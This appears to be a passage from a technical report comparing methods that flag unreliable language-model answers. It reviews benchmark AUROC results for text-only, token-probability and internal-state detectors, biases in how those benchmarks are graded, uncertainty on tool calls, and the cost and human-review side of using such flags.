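Conformal prediction and Fraunhofer's Uncertainty Wrapper both provide statistical guarantees for a model whose internals the engineer can't inspect, but conformal prediction's guarantees apply to sets of answers and the Uncertainty Wrapper's apply to single answers.

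Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*, compared the two methods with each other and with one built into the model. The Uncertainty Wrapper gave the most reliable estimates for single answers, a task for which conformal prediction was not designed. They also combined the two methods. For prediction sets, the combination adapted the size of the set to the difficulty of the case better than either method alone, and its coverage was closer to the target for different kinds of case.

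The second result is directly relevant to the local-history problem. It probably arises because the wrapper's decision tree groups cases by how error-prone they are, while an ordinary conformal threshold ignores those groups. A museum could try the same idea by calculating a separate conformal threshold for each leaf of its tree. The engineers would not have to guess in advance which topics need their own threshold, but every leaf would need enough marked answers, including leaves for questions that visitors rarely ask.

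## How well do the flags work in comparative tests?

A wrapper with a poor uncertainty score has to withhold more answers or delete more claims to meet its guarantee, so its usefulness depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. Most papers that propose a score test it on their own choice of models and questions, which makes their results hard to compare. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested many methods under the same protocol.

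### From AUROC to flags

These studies mostly report AUROC, which isn't enough to work out how many warnings a user will see. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 50 of them (5%) wrong. A detector that catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the right answers raises 40 + 95 = 135 flags. Only 40 of these (about 30%) mark real errors, because right answers outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1. If the wrapper withholds the flagged answers, 865 remain and 10 of those are wrong, so the error rate falls from 5% to about 1.2%.

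On harder questions, more of the same detector's flags are correct, but more of the answers it accepts are wrong. If the model gets 300 of the 1,000 wrong, the detector flags 310 answers, of which 77% are wrong, but 8.7% of the answers it accepts are also wrong.

Few text-only detectors can catch 80% of errors while flagging only 10% of right answers. That takes an AUROC of about 0.93 if the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. The table shows results for weaker detectors under the same assumption, again with 50 errors in 1,000 answers and a 10% false alarm rate. Real scores don't follow such neat curves, so the figures are only a rough guide.

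| AUROC | Errors caught, out of 50 | Flags raised | Flags deserved | Errors among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 40 | 135 | 30% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 23 | 118 | 19% | 3.1% |
| 0.70 | 15 | 110 | 14% | 3.9% |
| 0.60 | 9 | 104 | 9% | 4.6% |
| 0.50 (chance) | 5 | 100 | 5% | 5.0% |

Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY measured how many hallucinations their detectors caught at fixed false alarm rates between 1% and 15%, because reviewers have limited time. Raising the rate from 5% to 15% caught substantially more hallucinations on three of their seven datasets, but made little difference on their financial summaries and their questions about regulatory filings.

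### Twenty-four methods that need only text

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested 24 text-only methods on four models (two Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini). They used 500 questions from each of four sets. GPT-5.1 marked the answers for the three open-ended sets (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA) against reference answers. The table gives AUROCs averaged over those three sets and all four models, and the number of calls to the tested model per question.

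| Score | Calls | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase of certainty, converted to a number | 1 | 0.70 |
| One stated confidence | 1 | 0.72 |
| Stated confidences for several candidate answers | 1 | 0.77 |
| Semantic entropy | 6 | 0.76 |
| Degree (similarity between answers) | 6 | 0.78 |
| SelfCheckGPT, classifier version | 6 | 0.78 |
| One stated confidence, combined over five replies | 5 | 0.81 |
| Confidences for several candidates, combined over five replies | 5 | 0.83 |

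In the method with several candidates, the model must divide 100% between the candidate answers and a "none of the above" option. It might put 62% on Paris, 18% on London, 5% on Berlin and 15% on none of these. This method ranked answers about as well with a single reply as semantic entropy did with six calls. It was also better calibrated than ordinary stated confidence, with an average calibration error of 0.14 compared with 0.23.

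SteerConf had the highest AUROC overall. It asks the same question under prompts that press the model to be more or less cautious, and lowers the score if the answer or the confidence changes. But its scores for GPT-5-mini were far too low, because that model reacted so strongly to the most cautious prompt. Methods in which several copies of a model discuss the question did less well. Wang and Zhang suggest that copies with a minority answer switch to the majority answer, which can strengthen a wrong consensus.

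The methods differed more on GPT-5-mini than they did on average. A single reply with several candidates had an average AUROC of 0.82 on this model, while none of the eleven methods that measure agreement between samples got above 0.77, and semantic entropy got 0.72. Wang and Zhang suggest this is because GPT-5-mini varies its wording more than the other models even when the meaning stays the same. On CoQA, GPT-5-mini got about 5% of the questions wrong, as in the example above, and the single reply had an AUROC of 0.80. By the rough conversion in the first table, a flag with that AUROC would catch a little under half of the errors.

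Asking a model the same question several times can worsen calibration. On CoQA, GPT-5-mini's ordinary stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.01, but combining five replies raised the error to 0.11. The model was nearly always right and stated high confidence, so an occasional odd reply made the combined score too low.

The fourth set was a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which tests for misconceptions. Semantic entropy averaged 0.69, against 0.79 for a single reply that gave a confidence for each candidate. Its lower score fits the pattern of confident errors, which repeated sampling cannot expose. The best method, at 0.86, had the model explain the case for every option before rating them, but a chatbot user rarely has a list of options to supply.

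### What access to the model's internals adds

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets. The detectors need different levels of access to the model, so the tests used open models, four in total, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The next table gives the AUROC of the best text-only detector and the best detector that reads internal states for two of the models.

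| Task | Llama 3.1 8B: text only | Llama 3.1 8B: internal | Qwen3 14B: text only | Qwen3 14B: internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Summaries | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| School mathematics | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Science problems | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Code | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
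| Tool calls | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Multilingual multiple choice | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Text-only detectors perform about as well as internal ones in school mathematics. They fall furthest behind on tool calls and, for Qwen3 14B, also on questions, retrieved documents and science.

The comparison favors the internal detectors in two ways. It includes eight of them and only three text-only detectors (one in two versions), so the best internal score comes from a larger pool. Several of the strongest internal detectors are also trained on marked answers, using 60% of each dataset, while the text-only ones have no training. A text-only calibrator trained on marked answers, such as APRICOT or the classifier by Mbacke and colleagues, might narrow the gap, but Li and colleagues didn't include one.

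Giving a detector more access to the model doesn't guarantee better results. On Llama 3.2 3B, detectors averaged 0.66 whether they used only text, token probabilities or internal states. Among those that used internal states, averages ranged from 0.57 to 0.75.

Token probabilities help most when a single detail decides whether an answer is right. In one of Pawar and colleagues' questions, the correct date was 15 December 2022 and the model got only the year wrong, answering 2021. The two answers are so similar that comparing their meanings barely reveals the error. On that set of 200 finance and law questions, the best text-only score for GPT-5.4's answers had an AUROC of 0.54, while a score built from token probabilities reached 0.72. On the financial summaries, text did better than token probabilities, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.56.

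### Ensembles and the marked answers they need

Different signals fail on different questions, so an engineer might combine them. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) does this with a weighted average of agreement scores, token probabilities and the verdicts of language models acting as judges. Bouchard and Chauhan, who work at the American health company CVS Health, released the scorers as a free Python package, described in *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026). The package generates the extra answers, compares them and returns each score on a scale from 0 to 1.

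A set of marked answers determines the ensemble's weights. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* reports results for six sets of questions and four models. The ensemble beat the best single scorer in 18 of the 24 cases by AUROC and in 16 by F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the wrapper accepts.

The number of wins doesn't show how large they were. In an earlier version of the study, which gives F1 scores for Gemini 1.0 Pro, the ensemble clearly beat the best text-only scorer on only one set, the GSM8K mathematics problems (0.62 against 0.58). It tied on two sets and was slightly behind on three. But the best single scorer differed from set to set, and an engineer wouldn't know in advance which one to pick. The ensemble's main benefit may be avoiding a bad choice of scorer.

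Pawar and colleagues' results support this reading. Their classifier, which also combines signals, was best or tied for best in 11 of 26 combinations of model and dataset, and within 0.05 AUROC of the best in 20 of the 26.

Without marked answers, an engineer can't tune the weights and has to use fixed ones, as BSDetector does. Marked answers don't guarantee a good combination, though. When Bouchard and Chauhan combined scorers with logistic regression instead of a weighted average, the result did worse than most of the individual scorers. Pawar and colleagues didn't test whether a classifier trained on one kind of question works on another, so a museum that tuned its weights on trivia would have to mark answers to its own visitors' questions to learn whether those weights work for them.

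### Why published scores can mislead

Benchmarks usually use a program or another language model to mark each answer. If the marks and the uncertainty score share a bias, the score looks better than it is. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) proves that any shared bias distorts AUROC in a consistent direction, so more data doesn't remove the distortion.

Length is its main example. The probability of a whole answer falls as the answer gets longer. Many older studies graded answers by how many words they shared with a short reference answer, and long answers tend to score badly on that test too.

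In a hypothetical case, a model gives 100 short and 100 long answers, and 70 of each are right. The grading program marks all 70 correct short answers as right, but only 40 of the 70 correct long ones. A detector that rates every short answer as more reliable than every long one does no better than chance, with a true AUROC of 0.50. Measured against the faulty marks, its AUROC is 0.65.

The two benchmarks from 2026 use a language model to mark each answer against a reference answer, which avoids the crude word count but may bring other biases. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* suggests that vocabulary or writing style could influence both a judge's marks and a model's stated confidence, though it doesn't test this. If a judge marks assertive answers more leniently, stated confidence will look more accurate than it is.

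Response length can also predict errors for reasons specific to one dataset. Pawar and colleagues found that length was the strongest sign of a hallucination on SQuAD, where the right answer is a short extract from a passage, but they warn that this may reflect the format of the task. A detector that learned to rely on length would be no use for biographies, where right answers are long too.

F1 has a different weakness, which is that it depends heavily on how often the model is right. Gemini 1.0 Pro was right 70% of the time on the arithmetic set SVAMP, so accepting every answer would give an F1 of 0.82. The best text-only scorer's 0.89 is therefore less impressive than it sounds. Its published precision and recall imply that it caught about 65% of the errors and wrongly rejected 9% of the right answers.

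Some results in *OpenHalDet* also look odd. None of its more than 500 scenario averages is below 0.50, although a detector that works no better than chance should score below that about half the time. This is possibly because Li and colleagues chose the direction of each score after seeing the results, which would make useless detectors look slightly useful. On Qwen3 8B, two methods based on token probabilities have the same scores to two decimal places in four of the eight scenarios, which may be a copying error. Neither problem affects the large gaps much, but small differences between weak detectors mean little.

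Rankings are also uncertain when a model makes few errors. GPT-5-mini gave about 25 wrong answers out of 500 on CoQA, and with so few, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.04. In Pawar and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.4 and other models, the best method's confidence interval overlapped that of at least one other method on every dataset.

Results for semantic entropy can vary considerably between studies. Its average AUROC in Wang and Zhang's test was 0.76, close to what Farquhar and colleagues had reported. But Li and colleagues got 0.63 for question answering with Llama 3.1 8B, even though their version could use token probabilities. Pawar and colleagues' results on GPT-5.4 were mostly close to chance. An engineer therefore can't assume that a published figure will hold for another system.

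### Medicine, law, long texts and tools

These comparisons mostly use short factual questions, so a clinic or a law firm would have to measure its own error rates. None of Bouchard and Chauhan's six question sets is medical, and neither of the 2026 benchmarks includes a medical or legal dataset. The closest evidence on law comes from Pawar and colleagues' finance and law questions, on which text-only scores for GPT-5.4 were barely better than chance. Tao and colleagues' comparison of 80 models covered health and law, but only with multiple-choice questions.

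The evidence on longer texts is limited and not encouraging. Text-only detectors scored at most 0.70 on summaries with any of Li and colleagues' four main models. Pawar and colleagues' questions about regulatory filings need answers in several parts, but there were only 30 of them. Li and colleagues also give each response a single label, so a detector could do well on their test without showing a reader which sentence to check.

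Mistakes by agents can do more harm, because a model that calls other software can transfer money or delete files before anyone reads its answer. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues tested uncertainty scores on such calls in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026). Semantic entropy, which needs several samples, had no clear advantage over simple scores computed from the token probabilities of a single call.

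They attribute this to the rigid format of the calls. In a call such as *transfer(amount=500, to="Smith")*, the brackets and argument names are nearly certain, and most of the uncertainty is in "500" and "Smith". Counting only the meaningful tokens improved the simple scores. Sampling methods improved when the researchers compared the structure of the calls instead of their wording, so that trivial formatting differences no longer counted as disagreement.

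The result is bad for users who receive only text, because many providers no longer return the useful signal that takes the least compute. In *OpenHalDet*, stated confidence on tool calls had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.69. The better text-only method, which compares the wording of repeated calls, scored between 0.67 and 0.79.

Both studies evaluate single calls. An agent working through twenty steps can make a mistake in the third and then act consistently with it. Wang and Zhang point out that uncertainty in such tasks also comes from the agent's plans and from what its tools return, and that methods designed for a single answer may not suit them.

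### Do people act well on the flags?

None of these comparisons shows a flag to a person. They assume either that the wrapper withholds each flagged answer or that a reviewer always judges it correctly. In the example with 135 flags, a perfect reviewer would remove all 40 flagged errors and release the 95 right answers, leaving 10 errors among 960 answers, or 1.0%. If the reviewer recognises only half of the flagged errors, 30 remain among 980 answers, or 3.1%.

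Reviewers may become careless when seven out of ten flags are false alarms, or they may treat every unflagged answer as checked. An experiment could test for these mistakes by giving people the same answers with real flags, randomly placed flags or no flags, then counting the errors they accept and the right answers they reject. If real flags helped people no more than random ones, their AUROC would matter little.

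Flags save time if people use them well. At two minutes per check, reviewing 135 answers takes 4.5 hours, about a seventh of the time needed for all 1,000.

### Calls and delay

For 1,000 questions, asking for candidates with confidences takes 1,000 model calls, the same as answering without a wrapper, though the replies are somewhat longer. Combining five replies takes 5,000 calls, and semantic entropy with a separate main answer takes 6,000.

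Li and colleagues measured how long each detector took for 100 answers on Llama 3.2 3B, including the time to generate any extra samples. Methods that sample repeatedly were consistently the slowest, and generating the samples often took most of the time. The extra time helped less on ordinary questions than on reasoning and code, where agreement between samples was more competitive.

A wrapper can send its requests at the same time, so that the user waits only for the slowest answer rather than for all of them in turn, but the bill stays the same. Comparing the answers also takes time, so Bouchard and Chauhan advise engineers who need a fast response to avoid comparisons that run a separate language model on each pair of answers. They suggest simpler text comparisons or a model acting as judge, although the judges were the weakest scorers in their tests. On SVAMP, the best judge had an AUROC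 of 0.51, while semantic entropy reached 0.88. The judges were models from 2023, and they expect that newer ones may do better.

An engineer could also take extra samples only where a first score, which needs one call per question, leaves doubt. If the wrapper asks for candidates with confidences on all 1,000 questions and then takes five more samples for each of the 300 least confident answers, it needs 2,500 calls instead of 6,000. This second check would miss errors that the model states with high confidence, so the engineer should also send a random share of the confident answers to a person or an outside source.
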